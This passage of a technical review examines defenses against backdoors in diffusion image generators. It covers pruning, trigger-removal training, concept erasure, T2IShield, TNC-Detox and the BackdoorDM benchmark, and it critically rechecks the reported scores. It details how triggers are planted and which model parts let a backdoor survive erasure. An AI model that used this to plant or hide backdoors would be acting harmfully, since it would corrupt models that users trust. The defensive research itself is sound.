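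After pruning, the program fine-tunes the model on images that the model generated before pruning: 6,000 for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for CelebA-HQ. The fine-tuning loss combines the ordinary training loss with a term that keeps the pruned model's predictions close to the unpruned model's. The program compares the predictions only on clean inputs, so the pruned model doesn't relearn the backdoor from the unpruned one. Adding this term reduced the rise in FID on BadDiffusion's CIFAR-10 models from 5.8 to 4.0 points without affecting the ASR.

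### What pruning achieved

Jiang and colleagues compared Diff-Cleanse with Diff-Pruning on ten groups of models. Each cell in the table gives the range across the groups for one attack.

| Attack | Fall in ASR, both methods | Rise in FID, Diff-Pruning | Rise in FID, Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100 | 8.0–8.4 | 3.1–3.5 |
| VillanDiffusion | 93–96 | 4.4–7.9 | 2.8–4.0 |
| TrojDiff | 78–100 | 5.5–8.5 | 2.8–4.1 |

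Diff-Cleanse had to delete only 1 to 2 percent of the channels in each layer, while Diff-Pruning had to delete 5 to 13 percent. That probably explains why FID rose by an average of 3.5 points with Diff-Cleanse and 6.9 with Diff-Pruning.

ASR falls by the same amount with both methods in every group, which would be unlikely if parts of the backdoors had survived. More likely, the figures are percentage points, and both methods reduced ASR from below 100% to the same floor. For some TrojDiff backdoors, that floor is above zero. One target, for example, is the class of smiling faces with heavy makeup, and a clean model generates some of those too.

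Jiang and colleagues pruned the smallest share of channels that removed the backdoor. A defender without the real trigger couldn't tune the share this way, because doing so requires checking whether the backdoor is gone. But Diff-Cleanse never needed to prune more than 2 percent of channels, so a defender could reasonably start there.

Deleting whole channels was important, because when Jiang and colleagues only set weights to zero and left the architecture unchanged, the backdoor often came back during fine-tuning. In one BadDiffusion model, zeroing weights changed the backdoor instead of removing it. The model became worse than before because it began to produce the attacker's target image from clean noise, without a trigger.

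### Which repair to choose

Both methods need white-box access but no real images. Diff-Cleanse took about a minute to score and prune a CIFAR-10 model and another 40 minutes to fine-tune it on one data-center graphics card. Training such a model from scratch took 18 to 51 hours.

Elijah depends more on finding a good trigger. If the search returns the wrong pattern, the removal term trains the network to ignore something that never activated the backdoor. *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced triggers that Elijah's search can't recover, and the ASR stayed at 100 percent after the repair. The repair often reduced image quality anyway, raising the FID by as much as 15 points. A defender could try the same removal loss with a better search, such as the one in TERD (Mo and colleagues).

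In Jiang and colleagues' tests of Diff-Cleanse, pruning brought the real trigger's ASR close to zero even when the recovered trigger rarely produced the target. A weak recovered trigger may activate many of the same channels as the real one without being strong enough to produce the target. An unrelated pattern might not activate those channels, so pruning may not work when the search fails completely.

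Elijah probably damages image quality less than Diff-Cleanse does. Elijah's changes in FID are relative, while those for Diff-Cleanse appear to be in points. If a model starts with an FID of 18, a rise of 3.5 points is about 19 percent, roughly twice Elijah's average when the latent diffusion model is excluded. The comparison is rough because the two groups also tested different models and used different numbers of images.

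### When the known trigger stops working

A low ASR shows that one trigger no longer produces the target. Elijah's 20-update experiment is direct evidence that the backdoor can remain when ASR is low. Truong and Le's results give another reason to expect this. In more than half of the combinations they tested, the trigger their search recovered made the outputs more alike than the attacker's own trigger did, so the attacker's trigger may not be the strongest one.

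Researchers can test a repair with the real trigger because they planted it, but a defender has only the recovered trigger. Elijah's repair trains the model to ignore this recovered trigger, so a low ASR is almost certain when testing with it and is little evidence that the attacker's trigger has stopped working. The model may also contain a second backdoor that the search never found.

The way researchers count successes can also make a repair look better than it is. Jiang and colleagues count an image as the target only if its mean squared error is below 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a copy of the hat that is 0.04 too bright everywhere but otherwise perfect has an error of 0.0016 and counts as a failed attack, though anyone would recognize it. Elijah's results are unlikely to be inflated in this way, because they also show large drops in SSIM. For Diff-Cleanse, the evidence against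 such inflation is a few sample images.

A better check is to run the trigger search again on the repaired model, from several random starting points and preferably with a different method from the one that guided the repair. An and colleagues did this for their incomplete repair and found that the backdoor had survived. Neither they nor Jiang and colleagues report doing it for their finished repairs.

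## Removing a prompt-triggered backdoor from a text-to-image model

A service that knows a prompt trigger can delete it from incoming prompts. Filtering doesn't protect people who download the model and run it without the filter, and it damages legitimate prompts when the trigger is an ordinary phrase. In those cases, someone has to change the model itself.

A repair has to preserve both general image quality and the meanings of the words involved in the backdoor. Suppose an EvilEdit backdoor makes the prompt "beautiful dog" produce a zebra. After a good repair, "beautiful dog" produces a dog again, "zebra" still produces a zebra, and "beautiful" and "dog" keep their meanings in other prompts.

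### Erasing the target can leave the trigger working

Concept erasure changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer draws something, such as a particular celebrity or an artist's style. A defender who knows the backdoor's target, such as zebras, could erase that concept to try to stop the trigger from producing it. But honest users would then be unable to generate zebras, and the trigger might still work.

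In *Erased but Not Forgotten*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that linked a random string to a celebrity or an object. They then erased the celebrity or object with six published methods. The string still produced the erased celebrity in up to 82 percent of images and the erased object in up to 94 percent.

The outcome depended on which parts of the model the attack and the defense had changed. The table gives the trigger's success rate after object erasure with two of the methods. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) edits the cross-attention layers, and AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder. A rate of 10 percent is no better than chance, because the classifier that judged the images had ten classes.

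| Location of the backdoor | After UCE | After AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 10% | 83% |
| Cross-attention layers | 92% | 44% |
| All layers of the U-Net | 94% | 62% |

A backdoor in the text encoder gives the trigger nearly the same vectors as the word "bird", so when UCE changes how the cross-attention layers handle those vectors, it disables both the word and the trigger. If the backdoor is in the cross-attention layers instead, the trigger has its own mapping to images of birds, which an edit aimed at the word "bird" can leave intact. The same reasoning explains why text-encoder backdoors survive AdvUnlearn.

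Receler, another of the six methods, resisted these backdoors best, but it damaged the model. Even without a backdoor, erasing one celebrity with Receler cut the recognition rate for other celebrities from 92 to 67 percent. Braun and colleagues also found that backdoors survived in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX, a newer transformer-based model. They conclude that changes spread over more parameters are harder to erase.

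A 2025 workshop paper by Huang, Xiong and colleagues, *It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models*, reports similar failures with a different kind of trigger. Their model repaints an input image according to a prompt, and the trigger is a faint 64-by-64-pixel patch in the corner of that image. They poisoned 10 percent of the fine-tuning data and then used three methods (ESD, EraseDiff and RECE) to erase either Van Gogh's style or dogs.

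When the input contained the patch, Van Gogh's style returned in 72 to 91 percent of cases and dogs in 16 to 55 percent, depending on the model and the erasure method. Longer erasure lowered these rates, but not to zero.

To explain this, the paper estimates how much erasure changes the model's loss on a triggered image $\tilde x$:

$$\Delta \approx -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D_u}\nabla L(\tilde x)^{T}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x)$$

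Here $D$ is the fine-tuning data, $D_u$ is the part to forget, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The change is large when the gradients for the triggered image and the forgotten examples point in similar directions.

The paper interprets a large change as a sign of a stronger backdoor, which seems backwards, because the loss on triggered images should hardly change if the backdoor survives. The abstract's explanation, misaligned gradients, makes more sense, because forgetting one set of images then has little effect on the response to the other.

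A measurement in the paper fits this reading. Erasure barely changed the model's noise predictions on triggered images, with a cosine similarity of 0.978 between the predictions before and after. The backdoored model's similarity to a model that had never seen the forgotten data was only 0.854.

These results are strong evidence against using concept erasure to remove backdoors. They provide less evidence about repairs aimed at the trigger, because Huang and colleagues did not train any model to ignore the patch.

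### Mapping the trigger to an empty prompt

After its halving search finds the trigger word, T2IShield uses concept editing to change the model so that the word has the same effect as an empty prompt. Wang and colleagues, who developed T2IShield, tried two existing editing methods.

One was UCE, which here works like EvilEdit in reverse. It calculates new cross-attention matrices $W$ that make

$$\lVert W c_{\text{trigger}} - W_{\text{old}}\, c_{\varnothing} \rVert^2$$

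small, with further terms to preserve other words. The vectors $c_{\text{trigger}}$ and $c_{\varnothing}$ represent the trigger and the empty prompt. The other method, ReFACT, makes a similar change inside the text encoder.

Wang and colleagues tested both on 16 triggers, half from Rickrolling and half from VillanDiffusion, with 100 prompts for each. They also used CLIP to compare the repaired model's pictures with pictures from prompts without the trigger.

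| Repair | ASR | Similarity to normal pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.52 |
| UCE | 20% | 0.53 |
| ReFACT | 1% | 0.85 |

UCE cut the success rate of all eight Rickrolling triggers to zero, but the model then drew different wrong pictures, which were hardly closer to normal than the attacker's had been. Three VillanDiffusion triggers, "coffee", "kitty" and "mignneko", still worked every time.

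Wang and colleagues suggest that UCE struggles because triggers are usually meaningless tokens, which are harder to represent in cross-attention than in the text encoder. This can't be the full explanation, since the triggers "coffee" and "kitty" are ordinary words.

ReFACT worked against VillanDiffusion even though that backdoor is in the denoiser, which ReFACT doesn't change. It must have stopped the trigger's usual vectors from reaching the denoiser and left the backdoor in place. Later replacing the edited text encoder with a standard one would probably reactivate the backdoor.

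Making "coffee" equivalent to an empty prompt would also stop honest users from getting pictures of coffee. The similarity score can't measure this loss because the normal pictures came from prompts without the word "coffee".

### Training the model to ignore the trigger

As in Elijah's repair, a backdoored model's own responses to clean inputs can serve as the right answers for triggered ones. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, call their version of this idea self-knowledge distillation with cross-attention guidance. The model acts as the teacher when it receives a clean prompt and as the student when it receives the same prompt with the trigger added. Training changes only the U-Net and minimizes

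$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pred}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{attn}}, \qquad \alpha=0.5$$

The first term, $L_{\text{pred}}$, is the mean squared difference between the two noise predictions. The second, $L_{\text{attn}}$, is the mean squared difference between the cross-attention maps, averaged over the words. The defender needs the weights, the trigger and clean prompts, but not a clean reference model or the original training data.

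The teacher has no attention map for the trigger, because the trigger isn't in its prompt. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes: random noise, which scatters the trigger's attention; a blank map, which suppresses it; and the map of a random word. They tested the repairs on two BadT2I backdoors, one that adds a patch and one that turns pictures black and white. For each, people checked 100 pictures generated from prompts containing the trigger.

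| Repair | Patch removed | Style removed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure aimed at the trigger | 20% | 59% |
| Fine-tuning on the original images | 97% | 81% |
| Distillation without attention maps | 97% | 90% |
| Distillation, noise map | 100% | 85% |
| Distillation, blank map | 98% | 93% |
| Distillation, random word's map | 45% | 76% |

The paper's main results, 100 percent for patches and 93 percent for styles, come from two different versions of its method. A defender who didn't know the type of backdoor would do best with the blank map. Fine-tuning on the original images also worked well, but it requires the correct image for each triggered prompt, which a defender usually won't have.

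Attention maps improved removal by only three pictures in 100 for each backdoor. The paper also argues that they keep the repaired model's pictures closer to the original model's, but it supports this with sample images rather than a measurement. Most of the removal comes from the noise predictions. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, which leaves only the attention term, the repair removed no patches.

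The repair also worked with only part of the trigger, "New Trigger". Training with just "New" removed 99 percent of the patches, and training with just "Trigger" removed 95 percent. This is useful because a search may find only one word of a phrase. However, a model trained to ignore "new" may also respond differently to an ordinary request for a new car, which the experiment didn't check.

The method assumes that removing the trigger leaves the meaning of the prompt unchanged. That is true of an invisible character but not of "beautiful dog", because deleting the phrase also deletes the dog. A defender could delete only "beautiful" and use the teacher's response to "dog" instead. The paper doesn't test this or any other backdoor that replaces an object.

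### Replacing the affected parts of the picture

The same group also proposed Spatial Attention Unlearning. Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, describe it as a way to adjust attention weights, but the steps they give change the latent image during generation and leave the model's weights alone:

1. The program generates pictures with and without the known trigger and averages the latents of each group. The difference between the averages shows what the trigger adds and where.
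2. It compares each new latent image with this difference, location by location.
3. It marks the most affected locations with one mask, $m_p$, and a wider surrounding area with another, $m_s$.
4. It blends in the latent image from the clean prompt, more strongly under the first mask than under the second, and blurs the result slightly.

The blending formula is

$$h=h_p(1-m_p)(1-m_s)+\alpha\,m_p\,h_c+\tfrac12\alpha\,m_s\,h_c$$

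where $h_p$ is the triggered latent image, $h_c$ is the clean one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. This doesn't quite match the description. Where only the wider mask is 1, the formula removes the triggered latent completely and adds the clean one with a weight of only $\alpha/2$. With $\alpha=1$, half of the signal would be missing, so the software presumably rescales the weights.

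The method removed the patch from every picture in a test set of more than 100. It only partly corrected black-and-white pictures, and the paper gives no success rate for them. A style change affects every part of a picture, so the masks have no specific area to isolate.

Its practical value seems limited even for patches, because the program needs the latent image from the clean prompt each time. A defender who can generate that latent image could finish the clean picture and use it instead.

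### Repairing only the affected denoising steps

*Backdoor Sentinel* includes a repair method, TNC-Detox, that doesn't require knowing the trigger. It starts with one prompt that the paper's detector has flagged and the denoising steps where the noise predictions jumped.

The language model DeepSeek-R1 expands the flagged prompt into 100 longer ones. It adds objects, scenery or events before or after the original text but keeps that text word for word, so every new prompt still contains the trigger, whatever it is.

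The company then generates two pictures for each prompt, one with its backdoored model and one with a clean reference model. The company needs only the reference model's pictures, not its weights. The reference model could contain other backdoors, as long as it responds normally to these prompts.

Training adds the same random noise $\varepsilon$ to both pictures and minimizes

$$\lVert \hat\varepsilon(x_{\text{ref},t})-\varepsilon\rVert^2+0.1\,\cos\!\big(\hat\varepsilon(x_{\text{ref},t}),\,\hat\varepsilon(x_{\text{bd},t})\big)$$

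where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the network's prediction given the triggered prompt. The noisy pictures $x_{\text{ref},t}$ and $x_{\text{bd},t}$ come from the reference model and the backdoored model.

The first term, the ordinary diffusion loss, teaches the model what the triggered prompt should produce. With this term alone, the average attack success rate fell only from 85 to 39 percent. The second term penalizes similar predictions for the two pictures. Both contain the same noise, so a network that denoised both correctly would make identical predictions. The second term therefore trains the network to denoise the attacker's picture badly.

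This can also harm ordinary pictures, so Wang and colleagues gave the second term a small weight and trained only on the affected denoising steps. These were the first 20 percent of steps for the two BadT2I backdoors and the first 60 percent for EvilEdit and the DreamBooth backdoor. The repair used 50 updates with two examples each and took about three minutes on one data-center graphics card.

Training only on the affected denoising steps worked considerably better than training on all of them. On BadT2I's sentence trigger, 50 updates on the affected steps reduced the attack success rate to zero, while 50 updates spread over all the steps left it at 42 percent. Training on all the steps took 200 updates to reduce the rate to 0.3 percent, and it raised the FID for clean prompts to 50.6, compared with 46.6 for the limited repair.

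Wang and colleagues tested their detector on five attacks and their repair method, TNC-Detox, on all of these except VillanDiffusion. They compared TNC-Detox with UCE and ReFACT on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR), then the FID for clean prompts.

| Backdoor | Before repair | UCE | ReFACT | TNC-Detox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-character trigger | 100% / 39 | 0.8% / 129 | 0.5% / 39 | 0% / 44 |
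| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100% / 41 | 0.1% / 47 | 74.5% / 41 | 0% / 47 |
| EvilEdit, dog becomes zebra | 46.8% / 36 | 0.6% / 112 | 37.3% / 37 | 4% / 44 |
| DreamBooth, dog becomes toy | 92.9% / 55 | 91.4% / 73 | 81.7% / 55 | 2% / 35 |
| Average | 84.9% / 43 | 23.2% / 90 | 48.5% / 43 | 1.5% / 42 |

ReFACT preserved image quality but failed to disable most backdoors with longer triggers. Its near-perfect score in the T2IShield test came mainly from single-character or single-word triggers. UCE disabled three of the four backdoors but ruined ordinary images in two of those cases. It barely affected the fourth, the DreamBooth backdoor.

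Mapping a trigger to nothing is a poor repair when a backdoor replaces one object with another, as in EvilEdit. UCE stopped "beautiful dog" from producing zebras but did not direct the model to draw a dog instead. It lowered the FID for triggered prompts only from 134 to 116, whereas TNC-Detox lowered it to 60 because it used reference pictures of what a beautiful dog should look like.

The paper's figure of 98.5 percent of triggered samples invalidated by TNC-Detox is based on the average attack success rate after repair, which was 1.5 percent. That figure also counts prompts that didn't produce the target even before repair, including more than half of the EvilEdit prompts. The overall result is still strong, because TNC-Detox cut EvilEdit's success rate by about 91 percent and the average across the four attacks by about 98 percent.

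The average FID improved slightly after TNC-Detox, but only because the DreamBooth model's FID improved by about 20 points. In the other three models, FID worsened by 4 to 8 points.

### Results on SDXL

Wang and colleagues repeated the four repairs on SDXL but didn't test UCE or ReFACT there.

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | Clean-prompt FID before | Clean-prompt FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
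| BadT2I, one-character trigger | 100% | 0% | 58.5 | 64.9 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100% | 0% | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| EvilEdit | 65.1% | 5.5% | 58.8 | 62.3 |
| DreamBooth | 98.6% | 2.5% | 61.0 | 61.0 |

The repair suppressed the backdoors about as well as it had on the smaller model. The clean reference model was still Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a company can use a reference with a different architecture from the model it is repairing. This makes the method much easier to apply, since a clean copy of the same model may not exist.

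The quality scores are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues measured FID against the reference model's pictures rather than real photographs, and the repair trains on pictures from that same model. If SDXL's pictures became more like those of its weaker predecessor, the score could improve while the pictures got worse.

### What the quality checks leave out

A company with a clean reference model could use it in place of the backdoored one. Wang and colleagues argue for repairing the backdoored model because the company may have fine-tuned it on private data and want to keep what the model learned. Their experiments used public models without such fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the repair would preserve its effects. The reference model also can't supply a correct picture for the repair if the flagged prompt asks for a product that only the company's model can draw.

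They did check three artistic styles on the model with BadT2I's one-character trigger, using a vision-language model as the judge. After repair, the share of pictures in the requested style fell from 94 to 91 percent for Van Gogh, from 82 to 80 percent for Picasso and from 64 to 61 percent for Japanese woodblock prints. These losses are small, but the styles were unrelated to the backdoor, so this was the easier part of the test.

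The clean prompts in the EvilEdit experiment never mentioned dogs, so their FID can't show whether the word "dog" on its own still worked after repair. The researchers also didn't separately test requests for zebras without the trigger. Training the network to denoise zebra pictures badly could affect those requests, although the loss does this only when the prompt contains the trigger.

*Sealing The Backdoor* and the Spatial Attention Unlearning paper measure quality with CLIP-IQA, which uses CLIP to rate how good a picture looks. For the patch backdoor, the score rose from 0.65 before repair to 0.69 with the noise map, 0.71 with the blank map and 0.70 with Spatial Attention Unlearning. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues use CLIP-IQA to check that the repair preserves unrelated concepts, but the score, like FID, doesn't measure whether pictures match their prompts.

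Disabling the trigger can still leave concepts near the backdoor target damaged. Chen and Zhu found that a black-and-white backdoor spoiled ordinary requests for black-and-white pictures, and they argue that concept editing can disable the trigger without fixing this. ReFACT, for example, changes the trigger's meaning, but its loss has no term for restoring the damaged style. Self-distillation could have the same problem if the denoiser is damaged, because the student would learn the teacher's faulty responses.

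A better test would compare the repaired model with a clean one on prompts that don't contain the full trigger but mention the backdoor target, closely related concepts, or individual ordinary words from the trigger. For the zebra backdoor, these would be prompts about zebras, horses, dogs, and other things described as beautiful.

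## What benchmarks and reruns by other groups show

Most of the results so far come from the groups that designed the defenses. *BackdoorDM* is a benchmark that runs many methods under the same conditions, and its developers had no defense of their own to compare. It covers nine attacks. BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion and InviBackdoor hide triggers in the noise of small DDPMs trained on CIFAR-10. BadT2I, Rickrolling, EvilEdit, BiBadDiff and the personalization attack target Stable Diffusion 1.5, as does a version of VillanDiffusion with a prompt trigger. Its four defenses are Elijah, TERD, T2IShield and the text edits of Chew and colleagues.

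### How the choice of score changes the result

In the benchmark's main test of object replacement, the attack tries to turn dogs into cats. The benchmark counts successes in two ways. An image classifier gives each picture a single label, and the attack counts as a success if that label is a kind of cat. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, answers whether the picture contains a cat.

EvilEdit succeeds on 37.1 percent of triggered prompts according to the classifier and on 61.1 percent according to GPT-4o. The classifier probably misses many cats, because it may label a picture of a cat on a sofa as a sofa. Even with clean prompts, it recognized the dog in only about half of the pictures. GPT-4o may overstate the success rate, since a picture with both a dog and a cat counts as a success.

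Rickrolling's success rate is above 95 percent either way. Its hidden prompt is "A photo of a cat", so the cat fills the picture and there is no other object to label. The rest of the user's prompt has no effect on the image, but the success rate doesn't measure this.

*BackdoorDM* adds a preservation score. GPT-4o lists the objects and descriptions in the prompt, leaving out the trigger and the object that the attacker replaces, and checks which of them appear in the picture. The score is the percentage of listed items that appear. For example, if the prompt is "A young man holding a cat on the street" and the attacker replaces the cat, the list is "man", "young man" and "street". A picture of an old man on a street scores 67 percent because it matches two of the three items.

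The table shows these scores in percent, along with the success rate after a program replaced words in the prompt with synonyms.

| Backdoor | ASR, classifier | ASR, GPT-4o | Preservation | ASR after synonyms, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95.4 | 96.8 | 5.5 | 100.0 |
| Personalization, learned word vector | 76.3 | 88.7 | 30.3 | 40.0 |
| Personalization, DreamBooth | 43.3 | 51.3 | 60.2 | no result |
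| EvilEdit | 37.1 | 61.1 | 85.3 | 45.0 |
| BadT2I | 24.8 | 40.3 | 82.2 | 83.3 |

Ranking the attacks by success rate gives nearly the opposite order from ranking them by how much they preserve of the scene described in the prompt. Rickrolling has the highest success rate, but its images have so little to do with the prompt that a user would soon notice. EvilEdit fails more often but keeps most of the scene, so its successes are harder to catch.

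Some attacks also did worse in the benchmark than in their developers' tests. EvilEdit's developers had reported success rates of up to 100 percent. BiBadDiff, which only mislabels training pictures, reached 34 percent in the benchmark. The benchmark's developers suspect this was because their prompts were longer than those in BiBadDiff's own tests, such as "A photo of a" followed by an object.

The benchmark compares GPT-4o's judgments with the classifier's but not with people's, so it doesn't show which success rate is closer to the truth.

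### How the four defenses did

TERD had the clearest success. Its filter for starting noise made no errors against BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion, which matches Mo and colleagues' own results. However, these tests used the common gray box and Hello Kitty triggers, and TERD's search often failed to find Truong and Le's more difficult triggers.

Elijah's repair worked much less consistently. The next table covers backdoors with a fixed target image. It gives the mean squared error (MSE) between the image generated with the trigger and the target image, which a successful defense should raise. The values after each defense are calculated from the changes that *BackdoorDM* reports.

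| Backdoor | Defense | Error before | Error after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Elijah | 0.020 | 0.36 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| VillanDiffusion, noise trigger | Elijah | 0.030 | 0.16 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
| TrojDiff | Elijah | 0.070 | 0.11 | 19.7 | 31.4 |
| InviBackdoor | Elijah | 0.095 | 0.095 | 58.2 | 18.9 |
| VillanDiffusion, prompt trigger | T2IShield | 0.001 | 0.16 | 28.8 | 64.6 |
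| VillanDiffusion, prompt trigger | Synonyms | 0.001 | 0.08 | 28.8 | 138.8 |

The repair appears to have completely removed the BadDiffusion backdoor, because the error of 0.36 matches the error with the DDIM sampler, where the attack fails even without a repair. The error rose less for VillanDiffusion, which suggests that part of that backdoor survived.

An and colleagues reported that Elijah removed TrojDiff's backdoors completely and raised FID by only 3 or 4 percent. In the benchmark, the error barely rose and FID went up by 59 percent. The repair ran for 500 passes over the data, compared with 11 for BadDiffusion, which may explain the loss of quality. The error before the repair is also puzzling, because it stayed at 0.07 whether the attacker poisoned 10 or 90 percent of the data. This may come from how the benchmark processes the images rather than from a weak attack.

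InviBackdoor optimizes its noise trigger to be hard to see. Elijah did not remove this backdoor but improved FID from 58 to 19, so a defender who checked only image quality would think the repair had worked. Elijah also failed to remove the backdoor that uses Han and colleagues' optimized trigger.

Replacing words with synonyms had very different effects on the dog-to-cat backdoors. It more than halved the success rate of the personalization backdoor with a learned word vector, probably because that trigger includes the word "dog". It didn't help against Rickrolling, whose trigger is an unusual letter. Chew and colleagues had stopped that attack by changing look-alike letters back to ordinary ones, but the benchmark used only synonyms. Synonyms also leave BadT2I's trigger, an invisible character, in place, which would explain why the attack still worked but not why its success rate doubled.

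After T2IShield was applied, the backdoors' success rate, the preservation score and the accuracy on clean prompts all fell to exactly zero for all five of these backdoors. If these scores are right, the repaired models could no longer draw anything a prompt asked for. An edit aimed at one trigger shouldn't cause that much damage, so a failed run, perhaps one that produced blank images, seems more likely. Either way, the zero success rate is not evidence that T2IShield can repair a model with this kind of backdoor.

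The benchmark's table also marks a lower preservation score after a defense as an improvement. That makes sense for grading an attack, but a user of the repaired model wants the score to be high.

The July 2025 version of the paper announces defense results for patch and style backdoors, but its tables cover only backdoors that produce a fixed image or replace an object.

### The same prompt detectors in four other papers

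*BackdoorDM* doesn't measure how well detectors separate triggered prompts from clean ones. The closest substitute is to compare papers on newer detectors, which usually include reruns of older ones. Wang and colleagues reran T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I for *Backdoor Sentinel*. Three other groups, each led by a different researcher named Li, reran the same three detectors for SET, BlackMirror and NDDL.

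In all four papers, the new detector beats these three on average, as one would expect when developers test their own detector. But none of the groups had an obvious reason to favor one older detector over another. The table gives the AUROC from the three papers that report it. The NDDL paper doesn't specify the version of T2IShield, so the table lists its T2IShield score under the norm test.

| Backdoor | Test | T2IShield, norm | T2IShield, covariance | UFID | NaviT2I |
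|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | SET | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| BadT2I, one-character trigger | *Backdoor Sentinel* | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| BadT2I | NDDL | 0.85 | – | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| EvilEdit | SET | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| EvilEdit | *Backdoor Sentinel* | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| EvilEdit | NDDL | 0.86 | – | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Rickrolling | SET | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
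| Rickrolling | NDDL | 0.86 | – | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| VillanDiffusion | SET | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VillanDiffusion | *Backdoor Sentinel* | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

NaviT2I has the best score, or is within 0.01 of it, in every row. UFID does well only on VillanDiffusion, which produces a fixed image. The groups agree on both findings, but many of their individual scores differ.

The largest disagreement is over T2IShield's covariance test on BadT2I, which scored 0.998 in one paper and 0.514 in another. Both groups used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and MS-COCO captions. The test has to be trained on triggered examples, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues had already found that it does worse when those examples come from a different attack than the one it is tested on. The two groups may have trained it on different examples, and they may also have used different versions of BadT2I. *Backdoor Sentinel*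 used the version that adds a patch.

NaviT2I did badly on the DreamBooth backdoor in Wang and colleagues' test, perhaps partly because it looks only at the first denoising step. The *BackdoorDM* benchmark compared neuron activity with and without the trigger, and in a DreamBooth model the differences became clearer as denoising went on.

Average scores also depend on which attacks a paper includes. In the SET evaluation, the covariance test averages 0.85 over four attacks. Adding IBA, whose trigger is a sentence structure, lowers the average to 0.69 because the covariance test scores 0.055 on that attack. Reversing the test's ranking on IBA would raise that score to 0.945.

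UFID scored 0.137 on IBA, possibly because it adds a random phrase to each prompt. If the phrase disrupts the sentence structure in some versions of the prompt, only some of the pictures will show the backdoor target, and the set will look more varied than one from a clean prompt. This wouldn't explain UFID's low score on Rickrolling, where an added phrase should leave the trigger letter intact.

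A trigger phrase doesn't always activate the backdoor. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, the EvilEdit backdoor worked on only 46.8 percent of prompts with the trigger phrase before repair, yet the detection test apparently counted all of them as triggered. A detector that judges finished pictures can't recognize the prompts on which the backdoor had no effect.

### Why one paper's scores are so much higher

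T2IShield scored 0.86 on EvilEdit in the NDDL test, but four other groups found it close to chance or worse. The prompts may explain part of the difference. The NDDL test used DiffusionDB, a collection of user-written Stable Diffusion prompts, while most of the other tests used MS-COCO captions. If the NDDL researchers inserted "beautiful cat" into prompts about unrelated subjects, a detector could also have reacted to the odd combination.

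Accuracy and AUROC are unusually close in the paper's main comparison, differing by at most 1.1 points for every detector and attack. Normally, AUROC is clearly higher. If the suspicion scores of clean and triggered prompts follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.86 allows an accuracy of about 78 percent at best, but the paper reports 85 percent. The two numbers would nearly coincide if the researchers had calculated AUROC from the final yes-or-no verdicts instead of the underlying scores. In that case, their AUROC values wouldn't be comparable with those in the other papers.

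The sampler is a less likely cause. Switching between four samplers changed the AUROC of TNC-Detect and NDDL by less than 0.04 in their developers' own tests.

### The same score with a different threshold

In the SET test, T2IShield's norm test had an AUROC of 0.999 on Rickrolling but an accuracy of only 86 percent. DAA-S had an AUROC of 0.783 on IBA and an accuracy of 49 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

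T2IShield did very badly in Li and colleagues' BlackMirror paper, which reports only yes-or-no verdicts. On Rickrolling's dog-to-cat backdoor, it caught 66 percent of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 53 percent of clean ones. The T2IShield developers' own figures for its norm test on Rickrolling imply that it caught 98 percent of triggered prompts and flagged 8 percent of clean ones. Evidently, a threshold chosen for one model and set of prompts may not suit another.

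The test was also very small. For most of the backdoors that replace an object or the whole picture, T2IShield's rates are consistent with a test of 35 triggered and 15 clean prompts, although the paper describes an even split. With 15 clean prompts, each false alarm adds almost 7 percentage points to the false alarm rate. Chance alone still can't explain the result, because a detector with a true false alarm rate of 8 percent would flag 8 or more of 15 clean prompts less than once in 100,000 tests.

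NaviT2I's results are more reassuring. It flagged 9 percent of clean prompts on average, close to the 11.5 percent expected from its threshold. Its reported rates are consistent with a test on 50 clean and 50 triggered prompts.

The BlackMirror paper also includes GrainPS, a white-box detector that checks whether the attention to each word fits the word's meaning. It caught 91 percent of EvilEdit's triggered prompts, compared with 62 percent for NaviT2I, at nearly the same false alarm rate. But one of GrainPS's false alarm rates, 0.89 percent, requires at least 112 clean prompts, so its figures seem to come from a larger test and may not be directly comparable.

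### Which generators the tests cover

Most of this evidence comes from small DDPMs and from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. *BackdoorDM* repeated its text-to-image attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where most were weaker. Success rates fell from 51 to 4 percent for the DreamBooth backdoor and from 40 to 8 percent for BadT2I's object swap. *BackdoorDM* attributes this to the newer model's more diverse training data, but attack settings chosen for the older model might also work less well on the newer one. The paper reports the same success score (67.7 percent) and preservation score (67.09 percent) for two attacks on the newer model, so at least one pair is probably a copying error.

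Two groups have also tested detectors on more recent models. The table compares NaviT2I's AUROC with that of each group's own detector.

| Model | Backdoor | Test | NaviT2I | Group's own detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | BadT2I, one-character trigger | *Backdoor Sentinel* | 0.957 | 0.966 |
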